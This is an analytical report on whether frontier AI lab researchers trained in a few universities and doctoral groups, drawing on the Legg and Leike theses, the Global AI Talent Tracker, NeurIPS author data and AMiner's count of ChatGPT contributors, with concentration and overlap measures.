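# Concentration of frontier AI researchers' training in a few universities and doctoral groups

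## The question and the background it needs

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek, train AI models that are among the strongest available. These frontier labs compete for customers, computing power and staff. Many of their researchers hold a doctorate, a degree that requires several years of supervised original research. Some studied at the same university as people who now work for a competitor, and some wrote their thesis under the same professor.

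Shane Legg and Jan Leike are one such pair. Both took their doctorates under Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist known for a mathematical theory of ideally intelligent agents. Legg finished in Lugano, Switzerland, in 2008 and Leike in Canberra, Australia, in 2016. Legg co-founded DeepMind and was still its Chief AGI Scientist in September 2026, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Leike works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He worked at DeepMind, then OpenAI, then Anthropic, where his homepage listed him in March 2025 as co-lead of the Alignment Science team. Eighteen months later, Fortune (2026) described a colleague, Evan Hubinger, as alignment science lead, so Leike's exact post may have changed.

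Does this matter for the two companies, or for anyone who relies on them to make different mistakes? The theses give some idea of how much an advisor can pass on. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) thanked Hutter for going through his work in careful detail, and remarked that not every graduate student gets such attention. One chapter began as Hutter's unpublished handwritten derivations. Legg checked the proofs, picked out the most promising learning rule, and implemented and tested it himself. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) credited Hutter with forcing him to be mathematically rigorous, and with the theory that made the thesis possible.

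That theory centres on AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every computer program that might be producing what it observes, weights each one, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No machine can run AIXI, but researchers can prove theorems about it. Legg and Hutter used it to define a formal measure of intelligence, which is roughly how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments. Leike then proved that the measure depends so heavily on the prior, meaning the agent's starting assumptions about which environments are likely, that it is "entirely subjective". Legg had also cited Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike showed that across all computable environments every possible way of acting is Pareto optimal, so the property does not distinguish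 AIXI from any other agent. Legg and Leike had both learned the framework as Hutter's students, and Leike used it to undermine results that Legg had relied on.

The case is also harder to interpret because Legg and Leike later shared an employer. In 80,000 Hours' careers interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018), Leike recalled that all three of DeepMind's founders had interviewed him for his job there. He and Legg then wrote papers together in 2017 and 2018 on training AI systems from human judgements. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was a co-author of the 2017 paper. If Legg and Leike agree about something today, the agreement could come from Hutter, from DeepMind or from working on the same papers. It could also predate all of these. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan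 Leike* (2019), Leike recalled that he came across AIXI online around 2012, while he was still a master's student, and was excited by it. Some of what looks like Hutter's influence may therefore be an interest Leike already had, which led him to Hutter.

### What a doctorate teaches

A doctoral student normally works under one main advisor for about four to six years, or less in some countries. Legg, for example, spent four years at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano. A doctoral group is an advisor and the doctoral students they supervise. Two people who had the same doctoral advisor are academic siblings, even if they never met. A lineage is a chain of advisors and students over two or more academic generations, such as a professor, the professor's students, and those students' own students.

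The choice of advisor determines much of what follows. In 2018, Leike advised looking for someone who supervises well, not necessarily the most famous professor, because famous professors tend to have little time. If he is right, a count of well-known advisors may overstate their influence, because the professors with the most former students at the labs may have given each student the least attention. Leike also advised publishing a paper before applying, so that professors can judge the applicant's research. Advisors therefore choose among people who already have some habits and interests.

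Much of what a student learns in those years is technique, such as how to prove a certain kind of theorem or set up an experiment. Less visibly, students learn to judge which questions deserve three years of work. They also learn a standard of evidence, because someone keeps telling them that the argument has a gap or that the result is ready to publish. And they meet other researchers. For example, Laurent Orseau, who works in the same area, appears in the acknowledgements of both theses, although they were written eight years apart and on opposite sides of the world.

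Some of this comes from colleagues and fellow students rather than the advisor. Legg described a colleague's encouragement to turn a few short proofs into a full paper as a turning point in his thesis. Leike thanked four friends among his fellow students for getting him to read more of Less Wrong and Slate Star Codex, two blogs whose readers were discussing the risks of advanced AI well before most computer scientists were. Students who had the same advisor at different times would not have shared these influences.

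A bachelor's degree from the same university is a much weaker tie. Undergraduates learn from dozens of teachers alongside hundreds of classmates, and most of the material is in textbooks that students elsewhere also use. Leike told 80,000 Hours that an undergraduate degree selects for remembering and quickly understanding things that people already understand well, while a researcher has to be comfortable with what nobody understands yet. Two people with bachelor's degrees from Berkeley share a campus and perhaps some friends, whereas two doctoral students of one Berkeley professor learned from the same person how to judge whether a result is good enough to believe. Any tally that counts all four under "Berkeley" combines quite different ties. It would also show no connection between Legg and Leike, whose degrees come from Lugano and the Australian National University.

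### Why several developers are thought safer than one

Suppose a single company built all advanced AI, and its safety tests missed a fault. Every user would then depend on a system with that fault, and no outsider with comparable expertise would be running a different test. With several developers, a fault that one team misses may be obvious to another. Rivals also have a motive to look for weaknesses in each other's products, and customers can switch if one company has to withdraw a model. Competition has its own dangers, above all the pressure to release too early, so this argument supports having more labs only as protection against error, and only to the extent that the developers' errors do not coincide.

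A common-mode input is something that several supposedly independent developers all draw on, so a flaw in it can make them fail in the same way. Engineers know the problem from backup systems. If a hospital's two emergency generators run off one fuel tank, contaminated fuel can stop both.

Machine learning has its own version, which Leike described to 80,000 Hours. An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier but cannot see inside it can train a separate network from scratch on the same data, possibly with a slightly different design, and search for tiny changes to a picture that make this substitute misjudge it. The altered pictures tend to fool the original classifier too, which Leike said had surprised him very much. The shared data set is the obvious candidate for the common-mode input, although similar designs and training methods may contribute.

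Frontier labs may share many inputs, including training data, chips, published methods and the tests they use to compare models. The training of their decision-makers could be another. If the heads of safety at three labs all learned from one professor that a certain kind of test is sufficient, all three labs might skip the check that would have exposed a problem, even if none of them copied the others. The more strongly their errors correlate, the less protection there is in having several labs. Shared training can also spread good habits. A professor who insists on rigour, as Hutter did with Leike, may make several labs more careful.

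### Four claims

The worry about shared training runs together four claims, and evidence for one of them is often taken as evidence for the rest.

1. A few universities and doctoral groups trained a large share of the researchers at frontier labs.
2. Advisors link rival labs: academic siblings work at competing companies, in posts where their judgement affects what the company does.
3. Doctoral training leaves a lasting mark on how researchers think, over and above whatever they brought with them.
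4. That mark leads rival labs to make the same mistakes.

Measuring concentration requires deciding which researchers to count, then counting where they trained. Tracing links between labs requires the names of individual advisors, because professors at a large university may disagree about nearly everything, and because an advisor who changes universities, as Hutter did, can connect people whose degrees look unrelated. Showing that training has a lasting effect requires comparing researchers with similar people who trained elsewhere, or with themselves at an earlier time. Evidence of shared mistakes has to include actual mistakes and show that labs with common training make the same ones more often than other labs do.

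Some of these claims can also be true while others are false. Training could be highly concentrated and leave no trace after two years in industry, or it could leave a deep trace that affects how people write proofs but has no bearing on safety. Only the last claim, about shared mistakes, matters for the protection that several developers offer, and it is the hardest to support with a list of alma maters. Legg and Leike are a clear example of an advisor linking rival labs, but two people are too few to show whether training is concentrated, and for the reasons already given, it is uncertain whether their training left a lasting mark. If their case is evidence about shared mistakes at all, it is evidence against them, because a student from the same doctoral group found the fault in the intelligence measure.

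### What would make shared training "deeper" than job moves

Job changes, rather than common training, could explain why labs might think alike. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, suggest that when a small pool of workers moves between a few frontier labs, the labs' habits will converge. They expect similar model designs, approaches to evaluation, ways of talking about safety and ways of obtaining data, along with a bias against new methods that might do worse at first. This explanation does not require the people who move to have studied together. Fletcher and Khan call it a hypothesis and do not test it.

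People often say that a shared education goes deeper than this. Checking that claim requires a definition of "deeper", and three criteria seem reasonable.

The influence must shape a researcher before their first job at a lab, so that no employer can be its source. This condition is the least informative of the three because it is true almost by definition for people who finish a doctorate and then enter industry, though internships and visits make it slightly less clear-cut.

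An advisor's former students must connect labs that the movement of staff does not already connect. In the opening case, movement connects more labs than shared training does. Leike alone has worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and his tie to Legg adds no lab to those three.

The influence of shared training must also be harder to undo. A company can change an evaluation procedure that a recruit brought from a competitor, and a recruit can drop an old employer's habits within months. Training counts as harder to undo if its effects last for years, through changes of employer, and in places that reward people for thinking differently. Most of the disagreement is about this criterion. Shared training counts as deeper only if it meets all three criteria; early influence that fades, or lasting influence confined to one company, would not be enough.

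### The opposing view

Many people in the field would assume the opposite, that researchers learn most of what matters on the job, and there are good reasons to think so. The largest models exist inside companies, and doctoral students seldom get to train one. Methods change quickly enough that a thesis topic can be out of date before the student graduates. Even in 2018, when Leike said that labs usually required the researchers they hired to have a doctorate, he added that some people left their programmes midway for industry and that research engineers did not strictly need the degree. He said the package of skills that comes with a doctorate was what employers cared about.

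Leike's own career supports this view up to a point. He left Canberra as a theorist. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said the tools from his doctorate helped him little with deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error, because so little theory existed for it. Experiments offered faster progress, so he took them up around the time he joined DeepMind. He also said it had been a mistake to get so absorbed in technical details that are needed to publish a paper on AIXI but carry over poorly to other systems.

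Leike continued to frame AI in terms of reinforcement learning even after his methods changed. In his thesis he had called it the best formal model then available for AI that surpasses human ability. Three years later, when he was an experimentalist, he still found AIXI useful for thinking about where the field was heading, and he described most of what people do with a mouse and keyboard as a reinforcement learning problem whose reward nobody had yet specified. This framing may not have come from Hutter, since DeepMind had built its best-known systems on reinforcement learning and would have encouraged anyone there to think this way.

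The two views make different predictions. If the job matters most, academic siblings at different labs should come to resemble their colleagues more than each other, and more so with each year after the degree. If the doctorate has a lasting effect, siblings should keep some of their resemblance, even if they have never worked for the same company.

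## Choosing whom to count and finding where they studied

Comparing academic siblings with their colleagues requires a list of researchers and a record of where each of them trained. Whoever compiles it must decide which people to count, which degree to record and which source to trust, and each decision can change the answer a great deal. The Global AI Talent Tracker, which the think tank MacroPolo started in 2020, is a useful example because it has gone through three editions and people often quote it on questions that its data cannot settle.

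### Whom to count

People who write conference papers are the easiest group to list. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is among the most selective meetings in machine learning, and its organisers publish every author's name. Analysts can use the same list to check each other's work, and can repeat the count each year. But the list includes many doctoral students who will never work at a frontier lab, and it omits anyone whose work never becomes a paper. If a company with a leading model hardly appears on the list, the count may be missing many frontier researchers.

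Results also depend on the cut-off chosen for "top" researchers, so a claim about them means little unless its author states that cut-off. In May 2019 MacroPolo (2019) split the research at the 2018 conference into a small elite tier and a broader upper tier. Chinese-born researchers did about 9% of the research in the elite tier and about 25% in the broader one. Digital Science, a research data company, uses a much lower cut-off and counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).

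A second possible population is the people named in model reports, the technical papers that labs publish when they release a model. These lists come closer to identifying the people who built the system, including engineers who never write for conferences. But labs follow different rules about whom to name. One may list everyone who helped, including legal and operations staff, while another lists only a core team or no individuals. A lab may also change its rule between reports, so a doubling in the number of names doesn't necessarily mean the lab has grown.

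The best group to count for a claim about frontier labs would be all their research employees on a given date. Labs do not usually publish staff lists, so analysts rebuild them from professional profiles on sites such as LinkedIn, and then have to decide who is a researcher. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a Stanford workshop at which participants struggled with who counts as an AI practitioner and which skills the work requires. The OECD's definition, quoted in *Technical Tiers in AI Talent* by the think tank interface, includes all "workers possessing the skills necessary to develop and maintain AI systems", which could mean most employees at a frontier lab. Job titles help little where a lab calls nearly all its technical employees "member of technical staff". A sensible precaution is to calculate each university's share under a broad definition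 and again under a narrow one. If Stanford's share falls by half, for example, the result depends heavily on the definition.

Founders and research leaders are the smallest group and in some ways the most relevant, since they decide which tests a model must pass before release. Their biographies are public, so a count of them can be nearly complete. But the count is easy to bias. In a list of twenty people, each person accounts for five percentage points, and an analyst who already knows that two heads of safety had the same advisor may define the group to include both. Analysts can avoid this by choosing a rule for whom to include, such as everyone who reports to the chief scientist, before looking up degrees. Choosing Legg and Leike because they share an advisor, for example, would not show how common that is.

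### Which degree to record

The computer scientist Kaiming He took a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate in Hong Kong. At Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, he and several colleagues then developed ResNet, a neural network design whose central idea is now part of almost every generative model. He is currently a tenured professor at MIT and a distinguished scientist at Google DeepMind, according to 凤凰网. Depending on the counting rule, he counts for Tsinghua, MIT, Google or Hong Kong, and only the last reflects his doctoral training.

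Most published counts use the bachelor's degree. Nearly every researcher has one, so there are few blanks, and it is a rough substitute for country of origin when nationality is unknown. Using it this way misclassifies some people, such as someone who grew up in India and went to college at MIT, who would be counted as American. The bachelor's degree is the wrong degree for identifying shared doctoral groups, because undergraduates learn little from any single professor.

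The doctorate is the right degree to count, but the data on it have more gaps. Some lab researchers left their programmes early, some stopped at a master's degree and some are still students. An analyst should keep "no doctorate", "still studying" and "unknown" separate, because merging or dropping them changes the result. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, 60 of them have doctorates, and 15 of those doctorates are from Stanford. Stanford trained 25% of the lab's doctorate holders but only 15% of its researchers. Both figures are correct, so a report should state which one it gives. When a profile lists "Stanford University" without a degree level, a bachelor's degree can also be mistaken for a doctorate. If a university's doctoral share is unusually close to its bachelor's share, the analyst has probably mixed the two degrees.

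The choice of degree also affects comparisons between countries. In the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), India is ahead of the United States in AI-relevant bachelor's degrees but not in doctorates, while China is ahead in both. The same report found that most AI-relevant doctorates from American institutions come from public universities, so a search limited to Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, which are all private, would miss most of them.

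Estimates of who stays in China differ in the same way. Tech Buzz China and China Research Collective's *China AI Atlas*, an early-stage website that groups researchers by the year of their doctorate, estimates that 79% of people with Chinese doctorates are in China today. The latest edition of the Talent Tracker gives 69% for people with Chinese bachelor's degrees. The samples differ, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but one would expect the second to be lower because that group includes people who left after college to do a doctorate abroad.

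### Where to look it up

No single source holds a complete record of who trained where. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly publications, comes closest in size. It lists each paper's authors and the institutions they gave, so it is good for counting workplaces. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) covers every paper at NeurIPS 2025 in this way, using the conference's own submission platform, and identifies Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three hubs. Papers do not list their authors' degrees, but an analyst can guess that people trained at the institution on their earliest papers. This works for a student who published steadily in one place, but not for someone who first published as an undergraduate, as a company intern or after graduating.

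Software also has to decide whether two papers by a "Wei Zhang" have the same author. It can wrongly merge two people into one career that moves between continents and unrelated fields, or split one person into several careers of a year or two. These errors are probably more common for Chinese names in Latin letters, because many different names end up with the same spelling. They could therefore distort the figures for Tsinghua or Peking University more than those for Oxford.

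Professional profiles cover people who never publish, but they are self-written, and a two-week course can look like a degree. Coverage also varies by country. The interface study of the AI workforce, *talent in talent out*, uses data from the company Revelio Labs and leaves out China's domestic workforce because the data were too limited. A count of frontier staff with the same gap would include Tsinghua graduates in California but miss those at DeepSeek. Comparing the number of profiles with each company's headcount should reveal such gaps.

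Personal homepages often give the doctorate, the year and the advisor in one place. They go out of date, as Leike's may have, but this mostly affects job details rather than completed degrees. More seriously, researchers who plan to publish or return to a university have more reason to keep a homepage than engineers do, so relying on homepages will make a lab look more academic than it is.

The best evidence is the thesis, whose opening pages give the university, the year and usually the advisor, as Legg's and Leike's do. Some universities delay online publication or put theses behind a library login, and a thesis does not show where its author works ten years later, so the analyst still has to match names. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database that relies largely on volunteers' submissions, lists degrees and advisors in mathematics and neighbouring fields, which makes it the natural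 starting point for linking people through their advisors. But an entry exists only if somebody submitted it. If volunteers have entered all of a famous professor's students but none of a less famous one's, training will look more concentrated than it was. The analyst can estimate this bias by taking a hundred researchers whose advisors are known from their theses and checking how many are in the database and whose students are missing.

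Analysts combine these sources. A reasonable approach is to check the thesis record first, then the homepage, then the profile, and to note which one supplied each entry. If two people independently code the same random hundred researchers, they will catch many of the remaining mistakes and can report an error rate.

### Three editions of the Talent Tracker

MacroPolo belonged to the Paulson Institute, an American organisation that works on relations with China. For the first edition its analysts took a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019 and recorded where each had gone to college, gone to graduate school and worked. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the exercise for the 2022 conference. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie China, a branch of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, took the project over. It published the third edition on 23 September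 2026 as the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*

The third edition is far bigger. NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and the analysts traced 10,280 of those authors. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the data came from OpenReview, the conference's submission platform, where researchers enter their own career histories. The analysts processed the histories with AI coding tools and had people check the results. They found that 57% of the traced authors took their bachelor's degrees in China and 13% in the United States, while 41% work in China and 34% in the United States.

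| NeurIPS conference | Papers | Bachelor's in China | Bachelor's in US | Work in China | Work in US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,428 | 29% | 20% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022, earlier figures | 2,671 | 47% | 18% | 28% | 42% |
| 2022, figures given in 2026 | 2,671 | 46% | 20% | 27% | 46% |
| 2025 | 5,823 | 57% | 13% | 41% | 34% |

The conference roughly quadrupled in size in six years, so a falling share does not have to mean fewer people. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) quotes the earlier workplace figures from MacroPolo's study, and the 18% comes from WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.* The two rows for 2022 cover the same conference but give the American share of workplaces as 42% and 46%. Different ways of handling doctoral students, or people with two employers, could explain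 the gap. The overall trend is larger than this gap, but a change of three or four points between editions is too small to rely on.

Sample size matters more for universities than for countries. In a sample of 675 authors, a university with 1% of the total has about seven, and it could easily have had four or ten by chance. In a sample of 10,280, the same university has about a hundred, which is enough to rank it with some confidence.

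The larger sample has a weakness that the earlier ones lacked. MacroPolo drew authors at random for the previous edition, whereas the 10,280 are the authors whose undergraduate and graduate histories could both be found, according to a Korean news report, 헤럴드경제's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026). If people who fill in their profiles differ from those who do not, adding more of them does not remove the bias. If none of the 15,397 untraced authors had a Chinese bachelor's degree, the true share for the whole conference would be 23%, and if all of them did, it would be 83%. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the range shows how much the 57% depends on the untraced authors being similar to the traced ones. They may not be, since a student applying for jobs has more reason to complete a profile than a researcher who has spent ten years in a company.

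### What the institution ranking ranks

The third edition also ranks institutions, with Peking University first, Tsinghua second and KAIST, a South Korean science and technology university, third. 헤럴드경제 states that the ranking goes by the institution authors belong to, and Stan calls it a ranking of workplaces. It cannot be a count of where people trained, because Google led it in 2022 and does not award degrees. The Carnegie Endowment nonetheless describes KAIST as third in "producing top AI talent", and the 헤럴드경제 article later repeats the phrase about producing talent.

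MacroPolo defines current affiliation as where authors study or work, so a doctoral student at KAIST with a NeurIPS paper adds one to KAIST's total. Its workplace ranking therefore mixes employment with some training still in progress. The people who matter here are those who finished their training and moved on, and the ranking doesn't credit them to the university where they trained, so someone with an Oxford doctorate who works at Google DeepMind counts toward Google's total.

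Oxford and ETH Zurich have dropped out of the ranking because other institutions now have more NeurIPS authors. The number of former Oxford and ETH Zurich students working at frontier labs could still have risen in the same years. Similarly, Peking University now ranks first and Berkeley has fallen out of the top ten since 2022, but this does not establish that Peking trained more lab researchers than Berkeley did.

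### The Economist's count of the same conference

The Economist analysed NeurIPS 2025 and found that 51% of authors had started out in China, up from 29% in 2019, 凤凰网 reports. Nine of the ten leading undergraduate institutions were Chinese. Tsinghua accounted for 4% of authors, and MIT, the leading American university, for 1%. Unlike the Carnegie ranking, this one is based on where people studied, though only at the bachelor's level. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports the finding less precisely, saying that half of "all presenting researchers" began their careers in China, which replaces authors with presenters and degrees with careers.

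The Economist's share may be lower than Carnegie's (51% compared with 57%) because Carnegie's analysts did not trace every author. If 47% of the untraced authors had Chinese bachelor's degrees, compared with 57% of those traced, the share for the whole conference would be 51%. Both studies found that roughly half or more of the authors went to college in China. Their agreement on growth since 2019 is weaker, because The Economist's 29% for that year is identical to MacroPolo's and may well be the same figure.

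More than half of these authors studied in China, but Tsinghua, one of the country's most famous universities, taught only one in 25. If no university has a larger share, the authors' undergraduate training is at least as spread out as if 25 universities had taught equal numbers of them. Training had begun to spread out by 2019. MacroPolo (2019) counted about 100 Chinese authors at the 2009 conference and nearly 1,000 a decade later, and attributed much of the growth to universities below the top rank. Tsinghua, Peking and a few others had dominated before then. These numbers support the claim that most AI researchers come from China, but not the claim that a few universities trained most of them. They don't show whether doctorates are more concentrated.

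### Following the 2019 authors

Sheehan and Zhuang went back to their 2019 sample to check whether Chinese researchers had left America in large numbers. The share of authors working in China had risen from 11% in 2019 to 41% in 2025, but the counts, taken every three years, do not show whether people in earlier samples had moved. Of the 675 authors in the 2019 sample, 100 had a Chinese bachelor's degree and were doing research at American institutions that year. By December 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

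So emigration from the United States explains little of the change, at least for this group. More of it must come from new authors who never left. The third edition supports this, with the share of Chinese graduates who work in China rising from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. Because the group followed up had only a hundred people, the true rate of staying could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. Some may also leave later, since the *China AI Atlas* puts the usual delay before a return at seven to ten years and the follow-up came after six.

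One of the ten who went back was Yang Zhilin, who finished a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua in 2015, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded the Chinese lab Moonshot AI in 2023. Recording only his bachelor's degree would make it look as if he had trained only in China. His doctorate connects Moonshot to an American computer science department, and possibly to Carnegie Mellon graduates at the American labs it competes with.

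The follow-up also shows how quickly affiliations change. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 now work for companies, 40 are professors, and the other six are finishing doctorates or in temporary research posts. Many of those in companies were at universities in 2019. A list of conference authors from several years ago is therefore a reasonable place to find people who have since joined a lab, if someone looks up where each of them is now.

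### Why conference authors are a poor stand-in for lab staff

Authors at NeurIPS probably do not resemble the staff of frontier labs. The count includes lab employees only if they do work suited to a conference paper and their employer lets them publish it. Companies that treat their training methods as trade secrets allow this less often, and people who keep a large training run going may have nothing to submit. In 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta were all among the ten institutions with the most authors. Three years later, only Google was still among them, in seventh place. The growth of Asian universities could explain much of that change, as could companies publishing less, but the ranking alone cannot show how much each contributed. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek were not in the top ten in either year, which reflects the limits of counting conference authors and is not evidence of where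 those companies' researchers studied.

Degrees offer a more direct check. Counting only authors who work in the United States changes the Carnegie result. Based on totals in 헤럴드경제, about 1,250 of those 3,514 people (roughly 36%) have Chinese bachelor's degrees and about 1,210 (roughly 35%) have American ones. A lab's own list can differ even more. The Economist found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree of any kind from a Chinese university, which is less than half the share of US-based conference authors with a Chinese bachelor's degree, even though the test is looser. No standard correction would fix this, since half of the original line-up of Meta's superintelligence lab was of Chinese origin, according to a leaked list.

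A lab that publishes little can also distort comparisons between rivals. Suppose two labs employ the same mix of people, but one lets everyone publish and the other releases only papers by its theory group. The second lab will seem to recruit from the few universities that are strong in theory. An analyst working from conference papers would mistake this difference in publication policy for a difference in training. Searches for shared advisors have the same problem, because they can cover only researchers whose names are public.

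## Measuring concentration inside the labs

OpenAI credited 87 people when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within three months, AMiner (2023), a Chinese research database tied to the AI company Zhipu, had looked up where they studied. The team has since changed a great deal, but this is still one of the few public counts of a frontier lab's contributors by university.

AMiner found that 14 of the 87 people were from Stanford. Whether that is a lot depends on the kind of concentration being measured, and three measures each capture a different kind.

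### Three measures

If n of a lab's N researchers studied at a university, that university's share is p = n/N. The quickest summary adds up the largest few shares:

share of the top three = p₁ + p₂ + p₃

The combined share of a lab's staff who come from its top three universities is easy to explain, but it doesn't show how evenly staff are spread among the three. A lab that draws 12% of its staff from each of three universities scores 36%. So does a lab that draws 34% from one university and 1% from each of two others, though it depends far more on a single university.

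The concentration index separates the two cases by squaring each share before adding, and it includes every university:

H = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

The three universities with 12% each contribute 0.043 to the index, while the three with unequal shares contribute 0.116. Economists apply the same formula to market shares and call it the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Dividing one by the index gives the number of equal-sized universities that would be equally concentrated, so an index of 0.05 corresponds to 20 of them.

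H is also a probability. Draw a researcher at random, put the name back and draw again, and H is the chance that both draws produce the same university. In a small team the same person may come up twice, which inflates the result. A slightly different formula rules that out:

chance of a matching pair = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] ÷ [N(N − 1)]

Both formulas describe one lab. Cross-lab overlap compares two, by multiplying each university's share at lab A by its share at lab B:

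O = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …

If Stanford trained 20% of one lab's researchers and 10% of another's, it adds 0.02 (0.20 × 0.10) to their overlap. Two labs with the same mix of universities have an overlap equal to their concentration index. But if one lab hired only from Stanford and the other only from Tsinghua, each would have the highest possible index and they would have no overlap. Overlap is therefore the measure to use when the concern is that rivals will make the same mistakes, but analysts hardly ever publish it.

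### The 87 people behind ChatGPT

AMiner counted 14 alumni from Stanford, 10 from Berkeley, seven from MIT, five from Cambridge, four each from Harvard and Georgia Tech, three each from Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua, and two each from Rice and the University of Warsaw. No other university had more than one.

The top three universities account for 31 of the 87 people, or 36%. (AMiner prints 37%, which would fit a team of 83 or 84.) If the remaining 33 people came from 33 different universities, the concentration index is 0.061, about the same as if everyone were split evenly among 16 universities. On the same assumption, 5.0% of pairs of different people share a university.

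These figures treat each person as having one university, but many have two. Shengjia Zhao took a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate at Stanford. AMiner names him as one of the three Tsinghua alumni, and if he is also among Stanford's 14, he is counted twice. Long Ouyang went from Harvard to Stanford, and Nick Ryder from Rice to Berkeley. Double entries make the shares add up to more than 100%, and the top-three figure may count some people twice. They can also make the matching-pair figure too high, but not too low, because two people who both went from Tsinghua to Stanford would add two matches although they are one pair. Since each university counts a person only once, the chance that a pair has a university in common is at most 5.0%.

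The degree figures are also inconsistent. *Analyzing the research power behind ChatGPT* (Huang, 2023), an English translation of a Chinese news story, reports 27 people with bachelor's degrees (33%), 25 with master's degrees (30%) and 28 with doctorates (37%). Those counts would give 34%, 31% and 35%. AMiner's Chinese original has the same figures, so the translation did not introduce the discrepancy. The original adds that five people's degrees are unknown, which brings the total to 85, two short of the full 87. If 30 people had doctorates instead of 28, the total and all three percentages would be correct. A typing error in the number of doctorates is therefore the most likely explanation, though AMiner would have to confirm it.

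With either number, most of the team had no doctorate. If the doctorates are distributed across universities in the same way as the team's degrees in general, the chance that two random members both have doctorates from the same university is only about one in 150 to one in 200. The real pattern may be more concentrated. AMiner's tables list four people with Berkeley doctorates, including co-founder John Schulman, and give degree details for only about a quarter of the team.

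Recruits who came straight from university were more concentrated. AMiner identified 11 of them: five from Berkeley, three from Stanford, and one each from MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Harvard. In nearly a quarter of all possible pairs, both people came from the same university. Eleven people are too few to establish a pattern, but one would make sense, because a company that hires students directly tends to recruit where its staff know the professors, while people who join from other employers come from a wider range of universities.

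### OpenAI's wider workforce

The most recent usable count of university alumni at OpenAI is two years old. *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (Mortensen, 2024), a blog post from a marketing software company, lists 15 universities. Stanford has 192 alumni (13.0%), Berkeley 167 (11.3%), MIT 107 (7.2%), Carnegie Mellon 89 (6.0%) and Harvard 71 (4.8%). The next five, UCLA, the University of Southern California, the University of Washington, New York University and Oxford, have between 40 and 62 each.

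This count covers all employees, not just researchers. Mortensen puts 13% of them in operations, 10% in business development and under 5%, or 173 people, in research. The research figure is surely too low, since many people who do research have engineering titles. The university table does not break alumni down by role, so Stanford's 192 could include nearly all of the researchers or very few of them. AMiner's list is older but closer to a list of researchers, because at least 77 of its 87 people worked in research and development.

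The percentages don't match Mortensen's headcount of 3,531, since the 192 people from Stanford are 5.4% of that, not 13.0%. All 15 percentages fit a base of about 1,480, which is probably the number of people whose profiles named a university. If so, 13.0% is the better estimate, provided the remaining employees studied in similar places. If the counts instead cover all employees, Stanford's share is 5.4%. Another reason for caution is that the post's employee counts for three countries add up to more than the total headcount.

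Even Mortensen's headcount may be too high for its date. *OpenAI*, an organisation chart from the news site The Information (Palazzolo and Muppidi, 2025), put the company at more than 3,000 employees in November 2025, over a year after Mortensen's figure. An update four months later, also titled *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy, 2026), put it at roughly 4,500. Many of today's employees therefore joined after the university count, and the mix of universities may have shifted.

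The order of the top universities is more certain than the numbers. Business Insider's *New ranking* describes a chart from workforce.ai, a company that tracks online professional profiles. The chart's first four universities match those in Mortensen's figures, in the same order. However, the article describes Stanford as ahead "by a wide margin", while Mortensen's figures put it only 15% ahead of Berkeley. Business Insider warns that the chart does not cover the full workforce.

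With a base of 1,480 employees, the top three universities account for 31%, and the chance of a matching pair is again about one in twenty (4.8% to 5.5%, depending on how the people outside the top 15 universities are spread). If the counts cover all 3,531 employees, the chance falls to about one in a hundred.

### One pair in twenty, but almost every pair of teams

If a competitor had the same mix of universities as OpenAI, one employee chosen at random from each company would have about a 5% chance of having gone to the same university. With 20 employees from each, the chance that both groups include someone from Stanford, or both include someone from Berkeley, is about 98%. With 50 from each, it is close to certain, and it is still about 98% using the lower shares based on the full headcount.

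The two results are compatible because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of people. Two groups of 20 people form 400 cross-company pairs, so if 5% of those pairs match, there are 20 matches.

Shared universities are evidence of unusual concentration only if two labs have more matches between their employees' universities than the companies' size and recruitment would lead one to expect. Finding Stanford alumni at both labs does not show this, because any two large employers that hire from leading computer science departments would have some. A journalist or regulator who links companies through their alumni will always get a dense diagram, and would get a similar one for two banks.

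Two workforces are almost certain to have some connection, which can still matter where one is enough. A researcher who wants to know whether a competitor has also seen a strange result needs only one old classmate there to ask. But if 95% of pairs have no university in common, shared schooling cannot directly make most of the two workforces think alike.

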